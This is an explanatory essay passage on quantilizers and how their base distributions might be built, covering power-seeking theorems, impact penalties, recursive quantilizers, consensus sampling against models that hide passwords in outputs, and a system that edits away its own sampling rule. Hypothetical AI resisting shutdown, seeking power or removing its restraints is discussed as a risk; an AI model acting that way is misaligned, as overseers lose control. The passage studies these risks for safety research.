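That share depends on how the designers write the list. In the thousand-plan example, where the disastrous plan ranks first, a 0.1-quantilizer picks it one time in a hundred. If the list instead contains 101 versions of that plan, differing only in the minute they start, it has 1,100 entries. The top tenth then holds 110 entries, and the quantilizer picks a version of the disastrous plan 92% of the time. If the designers instead split each harmless plan in the original list into ten versions, the chance falls to about 0.1%.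 The plans are the same in all three lists. The p/q limit holds each time, but p is 0.1% for the original list, 9.2% for the second and 0.01% for the third.

Continuous quantities have the same problem. Suppose a car has to cover 120 km at a speed between 30 and 120 km/h. If γ is uniform over speeds, the probability that the car drives faster than 100 km/h is 22%. If γ is uniform over journey times, which run from one hour to four, the probability is less than 7%.

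Designers also have to decide whether to define γ over actions or over outcomes. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Alex Turner and Prasad Tadepalli compare this to the difference between turning a steering wheel at random and driving to a random destination. One of their examples is the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player has five possible first moves. Suppose only one of them avoids immediate death. If γ is uniform over moves, the surviving move has a probability of 20%. If γ is uniform over the screens reachable 1,000 steps later, that move has a probability of nearly 100%, because a dead player can reach very few screens.

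### Why a uniform base favours keeping options open

Turner and Tadepalli proved that this preference for survival largely persists when a quantilizer selects from a uniform γ. Their theorem compares two groups of options, A and B, within a finite list C. Each option is a lottery, meaning a set of probabilities over possible outcomes. The theorem has three conditions:

- B contains n copies of A. This means there are n ways of swapping outcomes in pairs that each turn A into part of B, and each leaves the other copies where they are.
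- Each of these swaps leaves the list C as a whole unchanged.
- γ is uniform over C.

The variants of a score U assign the same scores to the outcomes in a different order. For any U and q, the variants that make the quantilizer more likely to choose from B than from A are at least n times as numerous as those that do the opposite.

Their small example is the video game Pac-Man, reduced to three outcomes: the player dies, eats an apple or eats a cherry. Let A be death and B be the two fruits. Swapping death with the apple gives one copy of A, and swapping it with the cherry gives another, so n = 2. If the scores are 10, 5 and 0, there are six ways to assign them:

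| q | Variants where survival is likelier | Ties | Variants where death is likelier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| 1/2 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| 2/3 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 1 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

Averaged over the six variants, the chance of death is one in three at every q, the same as under γ. So in this example the tendency to survive comes from γ rather than from quantilizing, because γ spreads its probability over more ways of living than of dying. Turner and Tadepalli found the same tendency in maximizers, satisficers and even agents that minimize their score. The count of variants doesn't give the probability that a particular system will behave this way, because designers don't choose U by shuffling scores at random.

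Survival is harmless in Pac-Man, but it is a problem in a machine that its operators want to switch off. Suppose a robot's day could end in 1,000 ways, and 999 of them require it to ignore a request to shut down. If γ is uniform over these endings, the probability of ignoring the request is 99.9%. The limit p/q is then at least 1 for any q of 0.999 or less, so it gives no assurance.

The result need not hold for other base distributions. The proof requires the swaps to leave γ unchanged, which keeps the cut-off score the same. Suppose γ gives the first outcome a probability of 90% and the other two 5% each, as it might if the first outcome were "shut down when asked" and γ came from obedient people. With q = 0.5, the quantilizer is more likely to shut down than to stay on under all six variants. With q = 0.1, two variants favour shutting down, two favour staying on and two are ties. With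 q = 0.05, only the top-scoring outcome is in the slice, so four variants again favour staying on and two favour shutting down.

Turner and Tadepalli conjecture, but do not prove, that the theorem extends to any γ under which every option in B is at least as likely as every option in A. The obedient γ doesn't meet that condition.

A researcher who works on agents with modest targets concluded from this that unsafe ways of reaching a goal may be too common for uniform sampling to avoid. The researcher recommended that designers instead choose among plans by explicit safety criteria, such as how much control a plan gives the system.

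### Weighting the base against high-impact actions

Designers could build such a criterion into γ. In the online discussion about overly predictable humans, one participant suggested giving each action a probability that depends on a penalty for its impact. The suggestion left the exact function open, but an exponential is a natural choice:

$$
\gamma(a) \propto e^{-\lambda I(a)}
$$

Here I(a) is the measured impact of action a, and λ sets how quickly an action's probability falls as its impact grows. The participant hoped this would give a mild optimizer that is explicitly low-impact without needing a complicated model of people.

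The penalty comes from attainable utility preservation, a method that Turner (2022) develops in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*. It penalizes an agent for changing its own ability to complete a range of other tasks. A factory robot that spills paint, for example, becomes less able to complete tasks that need a clean floor. The hope is that an agent that stays able to pursue random goals also stays able to pursue the right one, whatever that turns out to be. In small gridworlds, the method produced cautious but effective behaviour even when the other tasks were random. Turner doesn't claim that it reliably prevents an agent from seeking power.

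Another participant asked what this would gain over subtracting the penalty from U and maximizing the result. The reply was that a quantilizer is also mild in its internal workings, which might avoid trouble from optimizers that arise inside it. A more definite advantage is the quantilizer's bound. With this γ, maximizing U − λI is the same as rewarding a maximizer for behaving typically, which gives no such bound.

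For example, let λ = 1, and suppose 900 harmless plans have an impact of 1 and 100 disastrous plans have an impact of 10. The disastrous plans have a combined probability of about 14 in a million, so a 0.01-quantilizer picks one at most 0.14% of the time. A system that maximizes U − I picks one if U overrates it by a little more than 9.

All this depends on the impact measure being right. If it mistakenly assigns one of the disastrous plans an impact of 1, that plan's probability rises to about one in 900, some 80 times the combined probability of the other 99. If the plan also scores highest on U, a 0.01-quantilizer picks it 11% of the time and a 0.001-quantilizer picks it every time.

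The impact measure can miss harms. If all the other tasks involve moving objects around a hospital, a robot can leak patients' records and still do them just as well, so the leak has no measured impact. The measure can also be too strict. Curing a common disease would change a great deal, so γ would give it a very low probability, and a quantilizer with a moderate q would hardly ever do it.

### A base distribution that the system improves

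Abram Demski, a researcher at MIRI, proposed letting the system supply later base distributions itself. His post *Recursive Quantilizers II* describes a quantilizer that chooses among question-answering systems instead of actions. People can ask such a system ordinary questions, but they can also ask it for a safe distribution over question-answering systems, or for a way of scoring them. The procedure runs as follows:

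1. People supply a first safe distribution over question-answering systems and a first scoring rule. The rule draws on explicit feedback, such as example answers and judgments of whether a system's reasoning looks sound.
2. A quantilizer uses the two to produce a new distribution over systems.
3. The procedure draws two systems independently from that distribution. One supplies the next scoring rule and the other supplies the next safe distribution.
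4. A quantilizer uses these to produce another distribution, and the cycle repeats until a further round changes nothing.

In a practical version, developers would train an approximation of the distribution that takes less compute after each round. Demski had no firm proposal for setting q. It could stay fixed, or a third system could choose it.

The aim is to cope with imperfect feedback. The first scoring rule applies people's feedback literally, while later ones should interpret it better and detect people's mistakes. No system scores itself, so an independent one has a chance to catch its errors.

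Designers must trust that their first distribution and scoring rule are good enough for each round to improve on the last. The single-round bound doesn't ensure this. Suppose a quantilizer with good inputs produces a catastrophic system with a probability of at most p/q. Each later round needs two systems from the round before, and Demski points out that if either input is bad enough, the output will be bad too. If r_t is the chance of a catastrophic system after round t, the best general limit is then

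$$
r_t \le 2\,r_{t-1} + \frac{p}{q}
$$

With p/q at one in 10,000, this limit passes 100% at the fourteenth round.

Demski describes a more hopeful possibility, in which each round gets better at detecting catastrophes, so the risk per round shrinks quickly enough that the total stays very small. But he didn't see how to show that the improvement would be large enough.

He also worries that the right systems may be rarer than the dangerous ones. Many value systems are as coherent as ours and would reinforce themselves over successive rounds in the same way. If one system in a million has the right values and ten in a million have different but equally stable ones, q must be about one in a million to find the right one, and the bound p/q is 10. The wrong systems may fit people's feedback less well, but the bound does not account for that.

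One fix suggested in the discussion under the post is to sample only systems close to one that people already trust. Designers then need only assume that small changes are rarely catastrophic. But "small" is hard to define. A system could give almost the same answers as its predecessor and still propose a scoring rule that favours a complete reversal of values in the next round.

Another approach is to stop unless each new system has a much lower chance of catastrophe than the one before, perhaps half. The existing systems would have to estimate that chance, so one bad estimate could lead to a catastrophe. Developers also can't collect all their feedback before they start, and a system that has gone through several rounds may ignore new feedback because it is sure that people are mistaken. Demski came to suspect that quantilizers were the wrong starting point for this project.

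### Agreement among several models

Developers who have several models, but can't tell which are safe, could build γ from what the models have in common. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, give a method for this. It needs m models and a number s of them that the developers assume are safe. In each round, the method picks a model at random, draws a response from it, and looks up the probability that every model gives to that response. It accepts the response with probability

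$$
\frac{\text{average of the } s \text{ smallest probabilities}}{\text{average of all } m \text{ probabilities}}
$$

If it has accepted nothing after R rounds, it abstains.

Suppose there are three models and s = 2. If they give a response probabilities of 0.0010, 0.0011 and 0.0012, it passes about 95% of the time. A model that has hidden a password in its response might give that response a probability of 0.03, while the other two give it a probability of one in a billion. That response passes about one time in ten million, even if nobody could find the password by reading the text.

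The chance of an unsafe output is guaranteed to be at most R times the average chance for the s safest models. In a single round, the probability of drawing a given response is its average probability over all m models. Multiplying this by the acceptance probability gives the average of the s smallest probabilities the models assign to that response, which can't exceed the average over the s safest models. With R rounds, the chance is at most R times as large.

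The method is therefore at most R times as likely to give any particular response as the average safe model is, which is the same cap as for a quantilizer with q = 1/R. Kalai and colleagues don't rank responses by usefulness, but designers could use the method's output distribution as γ and quantilize over it. If abstaining is harmless, the expected hidden cost is then at most R/q times the safe models' average. The guarantee also holds for each prompt separately, if s of the models are safe on that prompt.

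Unlike the safety guarantee, the limit on abstention requires most of the models to be safe. It also requires the safe models to overlap, meaning that they give similar probabilities to the same responses. For two models, the overlap is the sum, over all responses, of the smaller of their two probabilities. If two of three models are safe and overlap by 0.2, the method abstains with probability at most 0.9^R. This limit is 12% for R = 20 and 0.5% for R = 50, but at R = 50 the permitted risk is 50 times that of the safe models.

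Kalai and colleagues tested consensus sampling on images from three sources. Two produced ordinary samples from the same image model, and the third hid a fictitious credit card number in its images. Picking a source at random would return an image with a hidden number a third of the time. Over 30 prompts, consensus sampling never returned one, and its abstention rate fell from 37% with one round to zero with four. The test was easy, because the two safe sources were the same model and the third gave zero probability to any image but its own.

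Separately trained language models can have very little overlap, especially over long texts. Suppose two models repeatedly choose between two equally good wordings, and one picks the first wording 60% of the time while the other picks it 40% of the time. Their overlap is about 4% after 100 independent choices and about six in a million after 500. With an uncooperative third model, the method could then take about 300,000 rounds to produce a response, and the permitted risk would rise by the same factor. The method works much more easily for short or tightly specified answers, such as yes or no. Kalai and colleagues also suggest having the large models write hints for a small, weaker model that is unlikely to hide anything, so that the small model produces all the responses.

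*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) criticizes the method for abstaining too often and for letting unsafe models work together to block safe responses. Its alternative never abstains. After R failures, it takes the rejected responses that came closest to acceptance and returns the one whose m − s largest probabilities have the highest sum. With three models and s = 2, that sum is the largest single probability, which an unsafe model can raise by concentrating its probability on its own response.

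The safety proof in *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* treats the chance of reaching this fallback as negligible, which is true only if the models overlap enough for R rounds to succeed. Kalai and colleagues proved that no method can abstain less than theirs without a higher worst-case risk. For instance, if the models have no responses in common, any response the fallback returns comes from only one model, which may be the unsafe one.

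More overlap doesn't help if the models share a flaw. An attacker has to plant a hidden trigger in more than m − s models, which is difficult if different companies trained them on different data. But some prompts defeat safety training on many models at once, and Kalai and colleagues expect their method to be less useful against such prompts. If every developer trained on the same poisoned web pages, all the models might give leaked passwords a high probability, and the method would accept them.

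## Does the guarantee move the whole problem into the base distribution?

Every way of building γ leaves designers with something to take on trust, whether it is the people they copy, the list of options, the impact measure or the number of safe models. This suggests that quantilizing has only moved the safety problem from the score into the base distribution. The argument runs as follows:

1. The guarantee is relative. A quantilizer's expected hidden cost is at most k/q.
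2. Designers who will accept an expected cost of at most τ (tau) therefore need k to be at most τq.
3. To know that k is that small, they have to judge the harm that γ does, including harm it does very rarely.
4. Judging that harm is as hard as writing it into U, which the designers could not do in the first place.
5. So quantilizing has solved nothing.

The k/q bound is a theorem, and rearranging it gives the limit τq on k. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of unsolved problems in the theory of agents, solves for q instead. Designers who know k choose an acceptable risk τ and set q to k/τ. If k = 0.002 and τ = 0.1, then q = 0.02.

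The limit is stricter than necessary if harm is unrelated to the score, but designers who can rule out a connection already know something about the hidden cost.

### Trusting an average

The weakest step is the claim that judging γ is as hard as writing a correct score. Someone who knew the hidden cost of every action could calculate k, but they couldn't work out any action's cost from k alone. In the thousand-plan example, k = 1 whichever of the 1,000 plans is the disaster. A maximizer's designers need the right cost for the plan that scores highest, and they can't tell beforehand which plan that will be if U contains an error.

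Demski and Garrabrant illustrate the difference with a large heap of apples, one of them rotten. A person who picks at random is very likely to get a good apple, even though nobody has vouched for any particular apple. If the heap holds 10,000 apples, a 0.01-quantilizer that ranks them by redness picks the rotten one at most 1% of the time. A person who always takes the reddest apple needs to know whether that apple is rotten.

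People can also count harms they could never have listed in advance. A hospital can learn that a treatment kills one patient in 10,000 without knowing why, and that figure is enough to choose k.

Designers who keep the maximizer have to trust something too. Demski and Garrabrant consider a Bayesian remedy, in which the system has a probability distribution over the ways its score might be wrong and corrects for them. This works in principle if the distribution reflects the possible risks well enough. They doubt that it will when the system has searched for proposals that look good under that same distribution, and they say human judgment couldn't be trusted under those conditions either. A quantilizer needs reliable beliefs about ordinary actions, for which there is a lot of evidence, while the Bayesian remedy needs them about extreme actions, for which there is hardly any.

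In *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, Jeremy Gillen expects limited optimization to make the designers' job easier because they can specify the utility function imperfectly and only for a single task, leaving the system uncertain about everything unrelated. The designer of a warehouse robot, for example, would not have to specify how much a forest is worth.

The relocation argument does hold for harms that people can't recognize even afterwards, because nobody can write such a harm into U or count it in γ.

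### What a track record leaves out

Some harms take decades to appear. Builders installed asbestos for many years before most people knew it was killing those who handled it, so an early survey of building work would have found little harm. Suppose builders used it in one wall in a hundred, and U rewarded cheap, fire-resistant walls. A 0.01-quantilizer could then use it in every wall. The harm would be at most a hundred times that of ordinary building, as the bound guarantees, but the designers would have put k close to zero.

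The harm an action does can also depend on how many others are doing the same thing. Imagine that each of a bank's million customers withdraws all their savings on 1% of days. The bank handles 10,000 such withdrawals a day without trouble, so anyone measuring the harm from a withdrawal would record zero. Now suppose a 0.01-quantilizer manages all the accounts and decides for each one separately. On a day when withdrawing scores slightly better than waiting, it empties all of them at once and the bank fails, even though no account's chance of withdrawal has risen by more than the permitted factor of 100.

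Designers could instead have the system draw one plan for all million accounts, so that the bound covers the bank run again. But γ then has to describe what a million customers do together, and there are far fewer records of that than of individual withdrawals.

### How many clean samples it takes

For harms that people do notice, designers can calculate how much evidence they need. If they want the chance of catastrophe in one decision to be at most one in 1,000, and q is 0.01, the catastrophe rate p must be at most one in 100,000. If p is exactly one in 100,000, the chance of seeing no catastrophe in n independent draws from γ is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 3/p. So about 300,000 draws without a catastrophe give 95% confidence that p is low enough.

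| q | Highest acceptable p | Clean draws needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| 0.001 | 1 in 1 million | 3 million |
| 0.000001 | 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion |

These figures are for one decision. To keep the total risk at one in 1,000 over 1,000 decisions, a 0.01-quantilizer would need a p of one in 100 million, and 300 million clean draws to support it.

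A base distribution that only just meets the requirement will nearly always fail the test. Even if its true p is half the limit, 300,000 draws will contain no catastrophe only 22% of the time. If p is a tenth of the limit, that rises to 74%. One catastrophe among the draws doesn't rule γ out, but the designers then need about 474,000 draws in total to reach the same confidence.

If one draw is a day of an accountant's work, 100,000 accountants produce 300,000 draws every three working days. Draws are therefore easy to collect for established kinds of work. Recording the harm and tracing it to the day that caused it is much harder.

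Testing the quantilizer directly would take a hundredth as many samples as testing γ. If it made 3,000 decisions without a catastrophe, designers could be 95% confident that its catastrophe rate was below one in 1,000, and they wouldn't need the k/q bound. But the system they are worried about would be making those decisions, and one of them might cause a catastrophe. Testing γ avoids this problem if γ is human behaviour, because people were going to take those actions anyway. The result for γ also holds for any score the designers choose later, while a test of the quantilizer covers only the score it used.

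For harms that an expert can spot in a written plan, the designers can compromise by drawing 300,000 plans, ranking them by U and having experts read only the top 3,000. If the experts find none catastrophic, that slice is probably safe enough for this particular U, and the designers have checked it without carrying out any plan. The check gives no assurance about harms that the experts would miss.

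Human history is the largest record without a failure. Cohen and Hutter observe that no one has ever gained total control over humanity. More than 100 billion people have lived, so if each life counts as one draw, p is below about 3 in 100 billion. Even a quantilizer with a q of one in a million, choosing one whole life as its single draw, would then take control with a probability of at most 3 in 100,000. But almost all of those people had no means of taking control. If only 1,000 of them did, the same reasoning puts p below 0.3%, and a 0.01-quantilizer could take control with a probability of up to 30%. The estimate depends almost entirely on which lives are comparable to the machine's situation. The record is even weaker evidence about human extinction, because no one would be alive to observe it if extinction had happened.

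### Is there a q that is both useful and safe?

A γ that passes these tests may still be useless. Taylor et al. (2016), a survey of open problems, identifies this as the main problem with quantilizers. It is hard to define a distribution that is safe to sample from and whose top 1% will probably solve the task.

The same survey describes a similar dilemma in teaching a system what a screwdriver is from 10,000 examples. If the system learns a concept that is too loose, it may produce a tiny screwdriver that is cheap to make and technically fits the concept. If it accepts only exact matches to the examples, it can't make a screwdriver at all.

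The two demands on γ can be compared directly. Let s be the probability that one draw from γ solves the task, and assume that U ranks every solution above every failure. A quantilizer with q equal to s or less then always solves the task, and one with a larger q solves it s/q of the time. Its chance of catastrophe is at most p/q. To solve the task every time with a risk of at most one in 1,000, designers need

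$$
1000\,p \;\le\; q \;\le\; s
$$

Such a q exists only if solutions are at least 1,000 times as common as catastrophes under γ. Raising q above s doesn't help, because the probability of success and the limit on the probability of catastrophe then fall by the same factor, so the limit on catastrophes per success stays at p/s. The next table applies this to three tasks with made-up probabilities.

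| Task | s | p | Usable values of q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting a routine contract | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million | 0.001 to 0.1 |
| A proof that one expert attempt in 10,000 finds | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 0.00001 to 0.0001 |
| A problem far beyond any expert | 1 in 1 trillion | 1 in 100 million | none |

In the last row, catastrophes are 10,000 times as common as solutions. Any slice narrow enough to guarantee a solution could consist entirely of catastrophes without violating the bound.

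Dividing the work into steps can help. If a hard problem takes twelve steps and an expert gets each one right a tenth of the time, the expert solves the whole problem one time in a trillion. A system that quantilizes each step with q = 0.1 would solve it every time. If the expert's catastrophe rate is one in 100 million per step, the system's total risk is at most about one in 800,000. This assumes that U can recognize a correct step before the whole solution exists, and that no harm arises from the combination of steps. The share trader who spells out a program is an example of the second assumption failing.

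When Taylor introduced quantilizers, she asked how an organization with a superintelligent AI could use a conservative agent to drastically reduce existential risk, for example by shutting down rogue AI projects. Knowing what capabilities this requires would show whether a conservative agent can provide them. A quantilizer may be enough if the job needs plans that a good official or engineer comes up with one time in a thousand. But if it needs technology that no person could design, a γ that imitates people will give almost no probability to useful actions.

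Carey's conditions for a suitable task are similarly demanding. It must be enough to outperform the human demonstrator by a modest factor, and people must have put everything important into either the score or the demonstrations. The system must not make rare, enormous and unnoticed benefits rarer. The score must rise steeply enough to justify departing from imitation. In 2019, he thought nobody yet knew whether any task of great strategic importance met these conditions.

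Gillen answers Taylor's question by proposing that the first very capable AI, restrained by limited optimization, should help solve alignment more permanently. People would then use that solution to build a more powerful system. The first AI would only have to do good research, which people already do, rather than transform the world. The proposal still requires good research plans in γ and a way to tell them from merely persuasive ones.

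### Successors that don't quantilize

Demski and Garrabrant also object that quantilization probably doesn't "tile". A decision rule tiles if an agent using it has reason to build successors that use the same rule. Maximization generally tiles, since a successor that maximizes the same utility tends to score best. A quantilizer also ranks possible successors by U, and a successor that maximizes U will usually outrank one that picks at random from the top fraction of actions. They conclude that a quantilizer has no special reason to keep its sampling rule when it improves itself or builds another agent.

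MIRI's answer to the worry about delegating to a maximizer also applies to losing the sampling rule, which is one more harm that must be rare under γ. Because the loss is permanent, it must be very rare.

Suppose the system maintains its own code, as a human engineer might, and γ gives a probability of one in 10,000 to an edit that removes the sampling rule. If those edits score highest, a 0.01-quantilizer chooses such an edit 1% of the time. After 100 such decisions, the chance that the rule is gone is 63%, compared with 1% if the system sampled directly from γ each time. To keep that chance to one in 1,000 over 100 decisions, γ must give such edits a probability of at most one in 10 million. The designers could also stop the system from editing that part of its code, but that protection would come from access controls, not quantilizing.

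A commenter on Gillen's post claimed that quantilizing agents can be reflectively stable, meaning they would choose to go on quantilizing. The commenter gave no argument but pointed to work by another researcher, Alex Appel, that was still unpublished in January 2023. If the claim is right and designers can build the agent as the result requires, they would not need γ to make every such edit rare.

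### Progress, a conditional result or a dead end

Taylor and her colleagues thought quantilizers were promising, despite the problem of finding γ, because a suitable adversarial assumption might make restraint part of a system's goal. Most of today's systems optimize mildly only because they lack the ability to do more, and that restraint will fade as they improve. On this view, a theorem that derives restraint from an assumption is progress even if no one can yet supply the base distribution.

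Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues defend weak guarantees in similar terms. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* gives a general bound on a quantilizing agent's regret. The bound can be very loose, but under weak assumptions it guarantees less than the maximum regret, which they call a significant improvement on agents that can lose nearly everything.

Gillen went further and wrote that limited optimization can solve "Goodhart's Curse". A commenter replied that it only limits the damage. Gillen agreed that the system would still favour overrated policies a little, but said this bias should stay constant as the estimate of value improves and the system optimizes harder. That would improve on a fixed q, because capability could grow without a matching growth in error. But it depends on designers measuring the estimate's reliability correctly, and they can only measure it on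 ordinary cases.

Another commenter on the same post questioned how much an optimality theorem is worth, since almost any sensible way of restraining an agent, including a KL penalty, is optimal for some worst-case problem. The choice of method should depend on which worst-case problem resembles the real one. Taylor's theorem applies when people know a safe policy and know nothing about hidden costs except that they are never negative. One researcher who values the theorem takes it to mean only that if designers are ever in that situation, they might as well quantilize.

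Demski and Garrabrant are close to this position. They find it appealing that designers can trust a class of actions without trusting any particular action in it, but they say the approach still needs a source for the trusted distribution, a way to estimate its average error and a way to choose the acceptable risk. They also worry that lowering q will keep improving visible performance until the system fails, perhaps suddenly. For them, progress would mean filling these gaps and finding a rule that still holds after the system improves itself.

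In *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, Jermyn took progress to mean escaping the trade-off between power and safety, and he hoped Taylor's targeted-impact variant might do this. The inequality above narrows the scope of his objection to ordinary quantilizers. When solutions are far more common than catastrophes, designers can gain a lot of performance while the risk, though it also rises, stays small in absolute terms.

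A harsher critic called quantilization a dead end because the problem is conflicting goals rather than maximization. A system that wants only a few trillion paperclips may still fight humanity if people would shut it down for making them. A researcher working on agents with modest goals replied that such a system should reject tasks that interfere with other people's aims, perhaps with a human jury approving its plans. The objection is strong against a quantilizer with a uniform γ, where resisting shutdown may be common, but weaker when γ comes from people, since very few human plans for making paperclips involve eliminating those who object. If the task requires so many paperclips that every workable plan provokes a conflict, the designers have set a bad task, and changing q won't fix it.

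The disagreement is partly about what alignment means. In another online exchange, one participant argued that an exact copy of a person should count as aligned with that person, and that an agent quantilizing over the person's behaviour belongs in nearly the same category. On this view, an AI that helped people work faster and better, without doing anything more dangerous than they would do alone, would solve a large class of problems even if it never learned what people ultimately want. The same participant accepted that confidence in such an agent should fall as q shrinks, and did not expect to rely on quantilizing.

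The other participant would reserve the word for systems that share human values. They thought a quantilizer was safe as long as it was only a slightly lucky imitation of a person. With more selection, they thought, it becomes an unaligned intelligence that picks whichever human-like actions serve its purposes. They suspected it would not take much selection for this to happen if the system quantilized step by step.
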